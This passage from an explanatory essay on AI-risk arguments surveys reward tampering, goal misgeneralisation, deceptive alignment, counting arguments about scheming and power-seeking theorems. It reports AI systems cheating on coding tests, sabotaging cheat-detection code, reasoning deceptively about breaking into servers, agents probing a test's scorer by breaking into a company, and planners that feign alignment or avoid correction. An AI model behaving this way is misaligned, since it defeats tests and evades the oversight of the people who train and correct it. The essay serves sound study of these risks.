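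A commenter on Cohen's essay understood the argument that an agent would interfere with its reward, but could not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. The commenter is right that catastrophe requires further assumptions. The agent must care about the distant future, which Cohen includes in his definition of a dangerous agent but not in his numbered list. The way it chooses actions must not penalize energy use or disruption to its surroundings. And keeping people alive must not be the best way to keep the reward coming, as it might be if the agent needed them to maintain its hardware.

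Changing either of the first two conditions could make a large difference. If the agent discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99 per step, it never has more than 100 units of reward at stake, and the same reduction in risk is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a unit. Even a small penalty for using energy would then outweigh it. But the designers could not simply subtract the penalty from the reward, because the agent would by then control the reward signal. They would have to build the penalty into how the agent chooses its actions, and Cohen says it is unclear how to do that. The argument is therefore more convincing about interference with reward than about extinction.

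### Whether training makes a system want reward

Alex Turner, who also objected to agents that search for highly rated plans, disputes the idea that a trained system will pursue reward at all. His 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target* concerns *policy-gradient* methods, a family of model-free RL methods. In the simplest of them, each action a that the system takes after a history h changes the network's parameters θ by

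Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | h).

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the network gave to the action, and R is the reward that followed. ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction to change the parameters to make the action more likely, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. R appears only in this update. The network does not need to receive it as an input, predict it or represent it.

In Turner's example, developers reward a system for picking up rubbish. The rewards strengthen whatever routines the network was using to recognise rubbish, go to it and put it away. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" in this way. The resulting system may steer towards tidy rooms without trying to increase the number that its trainers recorded.

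Cohen replies that no system could collect reward far better than any person, across many kinds of task, without trying to. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few attempts at each game to work out what raises the score, and then do more of that. Cohen counts this as deliberately optimising reward. He also thinks the dispute is partly about words. Turner would say that a program just wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes only from winning. Cohen holds that such a program violates the third assumption, and that a system that has to act widely in the real world is much less likely to have such a strong bias.

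The video game example shows that a capable system needs to use the score as information, but not that it would tamper with the scoreboard. As another commenter pointed out, a player who wants to win fairly will study the score just as closely as one who only wants a high number, and the two will behave differently only when they have a chance to cheat. The commenter who had questioned the step to catastrophe gave the example of a monk who works out that narcotics would feel wonderful and still refuses them, because they would change what he cares about. Cohen answered that if a system is trying to maximise reward, you can predict what it will do without knowing its deeper motive. That is true, but the two sides disagree about whether the system is trying to maximise reward or something slightly different.

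Both sides also appeal to the example of people, most of whom do not devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward circuits. Cohen thinks this is weak evidence about RL, because people have innate drives as well as learned ones. He makes a similar point about evolution, which rewarded reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Evolution could only test a trait by letting people live with it, and sperm banks have not existed long enough for it to favor people who want to donate to them. A training program with a good model of the world could test a policy in simulated cases before they happened, and so correct a goal that matched reward only in the past.

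Turner's argument has much less force against an agent that plans with a learned model of reward, because such an agent is built to maximize predicted reward. Its behavior then depends on what the model predicts about situations that have never occurred, such as a covered lens. If the model has learned only the display hypothesis, it predicts no gain from covering the lens with the paper. If it also assigns the camera hypothesis a reasonable probability, the agent has a reason to test that hypothesis.

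Language models trained by RL are a mixed case. Developers mostly update them by model-free methods, to which Turner's argument applies. But the models also reason in writing before they act, and during training they may learn to think about how someone will score the result. A network could still acquire a desire for reward, even though Turner's argument shows that nobody can infer one from the training method alone.

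### Scoring the future with today's reward function

If a planner does evaluate futures by their reward, its designers can choose which reward function it uses. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) examined a proposal that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 2007. They distinguish two kinds of tampering, in which an agent changes either the program that calculates its reward or the information that reaches that program.

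One example of changes to the reward program uses a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the program at first rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

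Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and let Θₜ be the settings of the reward program at that time. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times, so it gains if it makes later settings more generous. In Schmidhuber's design, an agent acting at time k maximises the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ),

which scores every future state by the settings in force now. Suppose the laboratory assistant considers rewriting its scoring program so that ruined experiments count as running. It scores that future with today's program, finds that the experiments have stopped, and sees no benefit.

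In one version of the design, the agent takes into account that different settings would change its later behaviour, so it has a reason to protect the present ones. On the grid, it leaves the special tiles alone but also avoids the user, so the user never gets to correct it. The other version plans as though it would always follow today's settings, and it neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user. Everitt and colleagues show that this second version has no incentive to influence the program, provided that the program scores states of the world directly and affects the world only through the agent's actions. However, this agent does not prepare for corrections and may leave itself unable to achieve the new objective.

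Neither version prevents the agent from covering the lens. In the box example, the reward program keeps turning the number in the image into a reward, so today's program would give the maximum reward to a future image of a 1 on a piece of paper. In a second grid, Everitt and colleagues let the agent add fake diamonds to its own view, as if taping small pictures to its camera. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with them and then walking to the goal area.

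They suggest two remedies for this kind of tampering. The reward program could use the full record of the agent's actions and observations, so that it could in principle detect the tape. Or it could score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the latest image, since an agent that has covered its own lens still has the information to work out where the diamonds are. The second remedy works only if the reward program can interpret those beliefs correctly. Cohen considers Everitt and colleagues' solution unworkable in general, because he thinks it requires designers to supply an accurate model of the world by hand. Everitt and colleagues say their principles still need to be turned into practical algorithms and tested.

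Schmidhuber's design also doesn't correct a reward function that was wrong from the start. The assistant would still mute the gas alarm, because today's program gives full marks for ten running experiments.

### Trained models that exploit their scorers

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what happens when a language model learns to cheat for reward. They told a pretrained model about ways of cheating on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by RL on tasks that they knew a model could cheat on, taken from Anthropic's own training programme. One trick was to end the test program early with an exit code that signals success.

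The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways the researchers had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers involved deceptive reasoning. In one published example, it reasoned that its real goal was to break into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. Because the researchers had supplied the tricks and picked tasks vulnerable to them, these figures do not show how often ordinary training would produce such behaviour.

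The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The model earned its reward by cheating with or without this instruction, so a simple desire for reward does not easily explain the difference. The result better fits Turner's account, in which the effect of a reward depends on what the network was doing when it earned the reward.

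In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. An agent might investigate a scorer because it wants a high score for its own sake, or because it has learned that satisfying the scorer is part of finishing a task. The incident doesn't show which was true of these agents, but it makes Cohen's first assumption more plausible, because they looked into where their scores came from without being asked.

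## Learned goals: how training could produce an aim nobody chose

Suppose the designers of the laboratory assistant had remembered to account for gas leaks. They reward the assistant for every experiment still running and subtract far more if it keeps one running during a leak. They then train it for a year in a building where gas never leaks. An assistant whose goal is to run experiments safely and one whose goal is only to run experiments would behave identically all year and earn the same reward. The reward function is correct and the assistant hasn't tampered with it, but the designers can't tell which assistant they have.

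*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler case. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so the agent earns the same reward whether it aims for doors or for red things. The rewards would differ only in a maze with blue doors or with red objects that aren't doors.

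More varied mazes would solve that problem, but not every problem of this kind. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A system whose goal is light and a system whose goal is pressing buttons will both press as often as they can. The reward always arrives with the light, so the training record shows which of the two is being rewarded. But training reinforces systems based on their behavior, and these two systems behave the same way.

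### When training produces a planner

Hubinger and colleagues call something an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is one, since it searches for network parameters that score well. If the network it finds also runs a search, for instance by comparing plans, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser*. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

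E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ is the policy π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The base objective is the one developers train a network for, and the mesa-objective is the one the network uses to choose its actions. Training scores only the network's behaviour, so the mesa-objective could be any objective that leads to good behaviour on the training data.

Training might produce a set of habits instead of a planner. Hubinger and colleagues expect planners mainly where situations vary a lot, and they illustrate this with a small model. There are N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy, and training has P bits of selection to spend, where each bit halves the field of candidates. It can spend them on habits, which it has to divide among all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) of them on a search procedure that supplies x bits in whichever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

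(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 10 of them to build. With 5 kinds of situation, habits alone supply 200 bits to each and search alone supplies 100, so habits are better. With 100 kinds, habits supply only 10 bits to each, while search still supplies 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it fits the fact that a few rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, whereas the best chess programs of the time relied on search.

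A bias towards short programs in training favours search, because a method for solving any maze takes less space than a long list of turns. Memory also favours search, since it lets a network build on earlier steps, and today's language models have a form of memory in their written reasoning. Penalising computing time discourages search. Nearly all training uses *gradient descent*, which improves a network through many small changes to its parameters, so a planner is likely to emerge only if partial versions already improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues were sure that the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous mesa-optimisers, but they also said that nobody had a definition precise enough to test a given network.

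### Proxy goals and feigned ones

If training does produce a planner, the planner may pursue a *proxy*, something that coincided with the intended goal during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for clean floors. It might come to value sweeping dusty floors, and scatter the dust again to keep sweeping. Or it might come to value having dust in its vacuum cleaner, and suck the soil out of a potted plant.

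Proxies can be easier to learn because they take less reasoning to act on. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can decide much more quickly to avoid it.

A system with a wrong goal might also behave well to keep that goal from being changed, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. In their example, a robot on a small grid plays five rounds. The trainers want it to reach corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. They can correct it only after the first or second round. If it goes to B in the first round, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, they leave its goal unchanged, and it can go to B in the last three.

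This requires three things of the system:

1. Its goal covers what happens after training changes its parameters.
2. It understands that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

A system with a proxy goal goes wrong in situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions, whereas a deceptive system goes wrong when it predicts that it can get away with it. Training in more varied situations should therefore help against proxy goals, but a deceptive system would behave well in the added situations too. Ngo and colleagues point out that this good behaviour would also protect the hidden goal, because people would be more willing to deploy copies of a system that scored well, and gradient descent would strengthen the goal that had led it to score well.

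### The coin at the end of the level

The first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralisation used a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated new levels, so the agent could not memorise a route. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

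The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made the agent far more likely to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with the coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

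The learned behavior was harder to correct in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese placed somewhere in a larger region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the CoinRun agent was aiming at. Like the agent Byrnes described, it had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had been trying to reach the states the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114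 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

The experiment shows that a system can keep its skills and lose the intended goal, even when the reward is correct. It doesn't show that the agent was a planner with a goal of its own, and Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

Later work has looked for training methods that automatically find situations that reveal a wrongly learned goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores coins would therefore get more practice on levels where the coin is not at the end. Early results were promising, but existing versions of the method do not prevent every case of goal misgeneralization.

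### A language model that always answers A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made A the correct option. Then they trained ten small open models with RL, rewarding correct answers in the right format. A model could earn full reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

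On 135 new questions with shuffled options, one small model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family chose option A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, about the same as guessing. The version trained on shuffled options got 67 per cent right. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta fell from 82 to 31 per cent. The larger Qwen models received the same misleading training but kept solving the problems and rarely chose A by default.

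Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning but still chose A. Another language model, acting as judge, found this in 66 per cent of one model's answers, compared with 6 per cent after that model was trained on shuffled options. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found it in only 19 per cent of answers, so the exact rate is uncertain.

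The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, the small Qwen model chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time. On one prompt that offered a harmful option and an honest one, it picked the harmful option in 84 per cent of attempts when that option was A, and never when it was B. Further training on shuffled questions removed the habit in some models, but in two of its three training runs the small Qwen model still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on the other subjects.

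These results show that a correct reward can teach a language model something unintended that carries over to unrelated questions. But "always choose A" requires no planning, so it is closer to a habit than a goal. Developers would probably notice if every answer in their training data was A, and the models tested were far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects goal misgeneralisation to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model on narrow data, such as harmful advice, makes it misbehave much more widely. The Anthropic study of cheating on programming tasks, described in the previous section, found a similar effect. In those cases the training itself encouraged bad behaviour. Mishra and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, so their study is a cleaner test of whether training can go wrong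 even when the reward is good.

### How a goal could outgrow its training

Neither the coin nor the letter A gives a system a reason to act outside its task. Ngo and colleagues explain how goals might become *broadly scoped*, meaning they apply in many contexts, including ones far beyond the tasks developers supervised.

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" argues that a generally capable system will probably have learned concepts that apply well outside its training, and will probably form its goals from those concepts. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model to follow instructions in English, for example, but the model also followed them in French. A more advanced system might similarly follow instructions that took much longer to carry out, or called for more ambitious actions, than any it had seen in training. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler for a network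 to represent; "follow instructions", for instance, is simpler than "follow instructions in English".

People extend their goals like this too. Humans evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations. Even if networks generalise less broadly than people do, developers may train them directly on long and ambitious tasks, such as running a company.

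Ngo and colleagues argue that training could reinforce a wrong goal in three ways. Supervisors may consistently reward the wrong thing, such as convincing answers rather than true ones. The system may fixate on the reward signal, as discussed in the previous section. Or a wrong goal may be correlated with success across many tasks. For example, many real tasks require money or equipment, so a system might learn to value resources for their own sake.

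This account is plausible, but the InstructGPT example supports only part of it. The example shows that behaviour learned in a narrow setting can apply broadly. But the behaviour that spread to French was what the developers wanted, so the example doesn't show that wrong goals are especially likely to spread.

### Counting the goals that fit

According to the *counting argument*, a trained system probably has the wrong goal, because a great many goals fit the training record and very few of them are what the developers intended.

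Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this to *schemers*, systems that feign good behaviour to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any goal that lies beyond the current task, because a wide range of such goals would give it a reason to behave well for now, whereas a system that behaves well for its own reasons needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument, in which training seems to have many ways of producing a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless there is some reason to rule it out.

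The probability that an agent has learned the intended goal depends on how one divides up the possible goals. Suppose three goals fit the training in the maze with red doors: reaching doors, reaching red things and reaching tall things. If each is equally likely, the probability that the agent has the intended goal of reaching doors is one in three. But one could also say that the agent responds either to what an object is or to how it looks. If those two possibilities are equally likely, the probability is one in two, even though the agent is the same. Krakovna and Kramar's work on shutdown, which a later section covers, also depends on treating goals as equally likely.

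*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, makes this point with a famous puzzle that has no answer until someone specifies how to choose a random line. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line runs across the circle from edge to edge. The puzzle is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the line's two ends are picked at random on the edge, 1/2 if the line is drawn through a random point on a random radius, at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is picked at random from anywhere inside the circle.

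A commenter replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any sensible list of possible goals. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and responded that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Legs are common anyway, because evolution is not a random draw from those sequences. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it resembles how people actually train these systems.

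### Whether the argument proves too much

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a case where the outcome is known. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every rule that fits those 992 answers gets the others wrong, so counting suggests that the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned a pattern that carried over to them.

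Belrose and Pope also cite researchers who deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to these bad solutions but found a network that was 98.5 per cent accurate on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot infer from the number of bad solutions how often training finds them. They put the chance of scheming arising on its own at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

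Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper, replied that they should have counted settings of the network's parameters, because those are what training selects. A simple rule corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one. In a network with 40 bits of memory, for example, a rule that takes up 20 bits leaves 20 free, so about a million settings produce it. A rule that takes up 30 bits leaves only 10 free, so about a thousand settings produce it. By this count, the network should learn to add, because addition is much simpler than a table of unrelated answers. Belrose doubts that real networks work like this, and would be "shocked" if the kind of simplicity they favour had anything to do with program length.

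If training does favour simple goals, it will produce the intended goal only if that goal is simple enough. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay thought CoinRun was encouraging, because the agent learned to go for the coin even though astronomically many strange goals would also fit a few levels with randomly placed coins.

Byrnes answered that this would not apply to a system capable of scheming. Such a system could have any long-term goal, even a silly one like maximising blackness, and still earn full reward by giving the right answers during training. No set of training tasks would rule out the simpler goals. He accepted that counting provides negligible evidence of catastrophe if this kind of scheming is not a real possibility, and that scheming takes more computation than honesty because the system must track both the truth and its cover story.

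Belrose and Pope give another reason to think that training disfavours schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that it was safe to do so.

Carlsmith replied that the success of ordinary training doesn't settle the matter, because someone still needs to identify what training favours and show that schemers lack it. A schemer might pursue the same goal in training and in use, so a preference for consistency need not exclude it. He compared the problem to guessing where a man had dinner in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about his tastes, Chinese is a reasonable guess. Once you learn that he loves Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Carlsmith also doesn't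 think that simplicity helps schemers much, because the benefit of a simpler goal seems small to him.

The counting argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a well-behaved system has the intended goal, but it is only weak support for assigning a high probability to disaster. Evidence about what gradient descent finds in capable systems would quickly outweigh the argument.

### One goal, a wrong goal, an ambitious goal

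People who argue that training will produce a dangerous goal usually assume that the system has a single internal goal, that this goal is wrong, and that it is ambitious. A system can meet one of these conditions without the others. For example, the CoinRun agent's goal was wrong but very modest.

Belrose and Pope mainly dispute the idea of a single internal goal. In their view, a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and "goal" is a label people attach to the resulting behaviour. Even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any general way. They imagine hospital software in which a language model proposes treatment plans and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the software compared enough plans, they expect it to choose something absurd, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating,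 but they do not expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

Carlsmith objected that this leaves out how people actually pursue goals. Someone who buys a plane ticket to New York has a goal in mind and understands how the ticket serves it, and a machine that reasoned this way would have a goal in much the same sense. The evidence from simple systems leans towards Belrose and Pope, since the two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different things, and some of Mishra and colleagues' models reasoned to one answer but gave another. But those systems were too limited to show how a capable planner would be organised. A language model may also behave differently depending on which character it has learned from text, as a later section explains.

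The experiments show that training can easily produce a wrong goal when some feature goes along with reward throughout training. The CoinRun results show that a few counterexamples can be enough to correct the goal, but this is harder when counterexamples are rare, as they may be for a system that learns to value resources. The experiments do not show that a capable system's preferences would be wholly unlike people's. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for supporting that stronger claim with an analogy to evolution instead of a theory that data could test.

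Ambition of scale has the least direct evidence. One argument for expecting it is that goals don't have time limits unless something adds them. Carlsmith notes that this is another counting argument, because it assumes that goals reaching beyond the end of a task far outnumber goals that stop there. None of the experiments above tested whether a system's goals extended past the end of its task. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure what would encourage a goal that lasts from one training task to the next. They thought such a goal most plausible where training required it, for instance because an agent's actions in one task permanently affected later ones.

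## Power as a means to most goals

Premise 4 of the catastrophe argument is that power and survival are useful for achieving most wrong goals. If this is true, it hardly matters which wrong goal training produces. A system with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of proving mathematical theorems would both have a reason to take resources that people need.

In 2008 Omohundro listed several "drives" that he expected advanced systems to have regardless of their purpose, including protecting themselves, protecting their goals from change and acquiring resources. In 2012 Bostrom named the general idea *instrumental convergence*. He argued that certain means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Later writers often group these means as *power*, since, as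 Tarsney points out, survival, resources and information all add to what an agent can do.

Yudkowsky's essay *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the idea with a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Anyone who found it could infer, without knowing what it was for, that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because many different purposes require the same kind of engineering.

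### Useful means that an agent might not pursue

Thorstad questions the inference in Bostrom's statement from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The catastrophe argument also depends on how far agents would go to gain power. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the human race, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find it unappealing.

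An agent with a single goal and nothing to lose can be expected to pursue power if power is useful for that goal. Whether an agent with several goals would do so depends on how much weight each goal has. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that an existential catastrophe would set back many final goals, such as human welfare, so an agent that valued any of these would have a reason to avoid causing one.

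Goal preservation may not belong on the usual list of instrumental goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose the laboratory assistant drops its goal of keeping experiments running and takes up tidying shelves. After the change, the experiments are no longer its goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This argument is about what rationality requires, and a system might protect its goals for other reasons. For example, an agent that scores every future by its present objective, as in Schmidhuber's design, may have a reason to keep that objective.

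### Why most reward functions favour more options

Some critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have argued that people who fear machines will seek power are projecting human instincts onto software. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a source of power-seeking other than human instincts and found one in the structure of the environment.

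In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total. Let R(s) be the reward in state s, and V\*(s) the total that an optimal policy would earn starting from s. Turner and colleagues define the power of the state as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over all the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front converts a total into an amount per step. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, whatever they turn out to be.

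Suppose an agent can go left to an end state, A, where it stays forever, or right to a junction that leads to a choice of three other end states, B, C and D. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is so close to 1 that the reward at the junction hardly counts. The best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the power of A is 1/2 and the power of the junction is 3/4. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal three times in four. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the rewards at A and the junction, so going right would be optimal only half the time.

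The theorem itself doesn't require independent rewards. Take any reward function that makes A the best end state, and swap the rewards of A and B. Now B is the best, so the agent should go right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so every one favouring left has its own partner favouring right. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that left can never win. Some reward functions outside these pairs also favour right, because if C is the best end state, it is still the best after the swap. With end rewards of 9, 3, 2 and 1, for example, 18 of the 24 ways to assign them to the four states favour going right.

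Turner and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever one set of long-run possibilities contains a relabelled copy of another, as long as the agent reaches the two sets by separate routes. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's own score. The same reasoning applies when the single end state is the agent being switched off, which the next section discusses.

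A state with more power isn't always worth visiting. In one example, an agent can take a path to a state with a power of 3/4 or a path to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second path is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions.

Turner and colleagues also conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They did not prove this, and they say their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

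### Which assumptions hold for trained systems

The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, moves between finitely many states that it can observe, and receives rewards that depend only on those states. "Most" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, so we can apply the result to a real system only if we have no reason to expect one arrangement more than another.

Real systems are rarely optimal, and this can reverse the result. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one branch has two end states and the other has three. An optimal agent would have more power in the second branch, but reaching two of its end states requires finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those actions, so in practice it can reach more end states in the first branch. Similarly, some choice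 of numbers would win you the lottery, but you can't reliably win without knowing which numbers to choose.

The assumption about states is easier to relax, at least in principle. Real systems usually see only part of their surroundings, but Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to still hold. The model can also handle a reward that depends on how the agent reached a result, if each state includes enough of the agent's history. But this changes the number of states, which affects the theorem's conclusion.

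Thorstad shows how much this matters by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would seem to make the danger easy to avoid. But a sophisticated agent would presumably see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally. The number of states is then no guide to what the agent will do, in Dreamland or anywhere else. In the fork example, if B, C and D differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about, they all have the same reward, and the chance that going right is optimal falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

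The assumption that we are ignorant of the agent's goals is the hardest to defend. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more ways to rearrange the values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

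Turner has since moved away from this theorem. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and says the results are informative about utility functions inside a planner but not about optimal policies for a reward function. This fits his argument, described earlier, that training on a reward does not necessarily make a system want reward.

In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing a system's goal redirects its choices. Suppose a satisficer at the fork checks the four end states in random order and heads for the first one that is good enough. If it finds one, it will go right three times in four, just as a maximiser would. Turner thinks this version is more likely to apply to realistic agents. It still relies on counting possible goals, so it needs a separate account of which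 goals training is likely to produce.

### Any utility function over outcomes

Tarsney drops the assumption that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. His agent makes a finite series of choices, interrupted by chance events, until it reaches a final outcome. It maximises expected utility, and can have any utility function over final outcomes. Roughly, the agent has more power in positions from which it can bring about a larger set of lotteries over these outcomes.

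Tarsney draws the utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives complete indifference between outcomes a probability of zero. He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

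In the simplest comparison, one position offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more. Suppose an agent can bring about X or Y from the first position, and X, Y or Z from the second. If it has no ties in its preferences, Z is its favourite one time in three, and it picks the second position. Otherwise the two positions are equally good and it chooses between them at random, so it picks the second position two times in three overall. Tarsney proves that power of this kind is strictly convergent. With some idealisation, this kind of power includes survival, since an agent that survives could still choose to do nothing. It also includes free information, which the agent can always ignore.

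A stronger kind of power makes the agent better able to bring about any outcome, as extra money or energy might. Suppose that in one position an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50 per cent chance, and in another it can give any one of them an 80 per cent chance, with the other two outcomes splitting the remainder equally in both cases. Any agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes will prefer the second position, so power of this kind is absolutely convergent. Agents will also take risks to get it. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 would accept up to a 37.5 per cent chance of ending up with nothing to move from the first position to the second.

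Real choices rarely fit either comparison, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. This covers more cases but gives weaker results. Suppose an agent can go up, which makes X more likely than Y, or go down, where it can choose between two lotteries that both make Y more likely than X. The chance of Z is the same in every case. Going down offers more lotteries, but an agent that prefers X to Y will still go up, so a random agent is equally likely to go either way. But if the larger set expands on a relabelled copy of the smaller one in every direction, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set.

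The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without sacrifice, then by definition it helps you pursue them. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but informative, because they show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. The results also bring together survival, information and resources, which earlier writers had listed separately.

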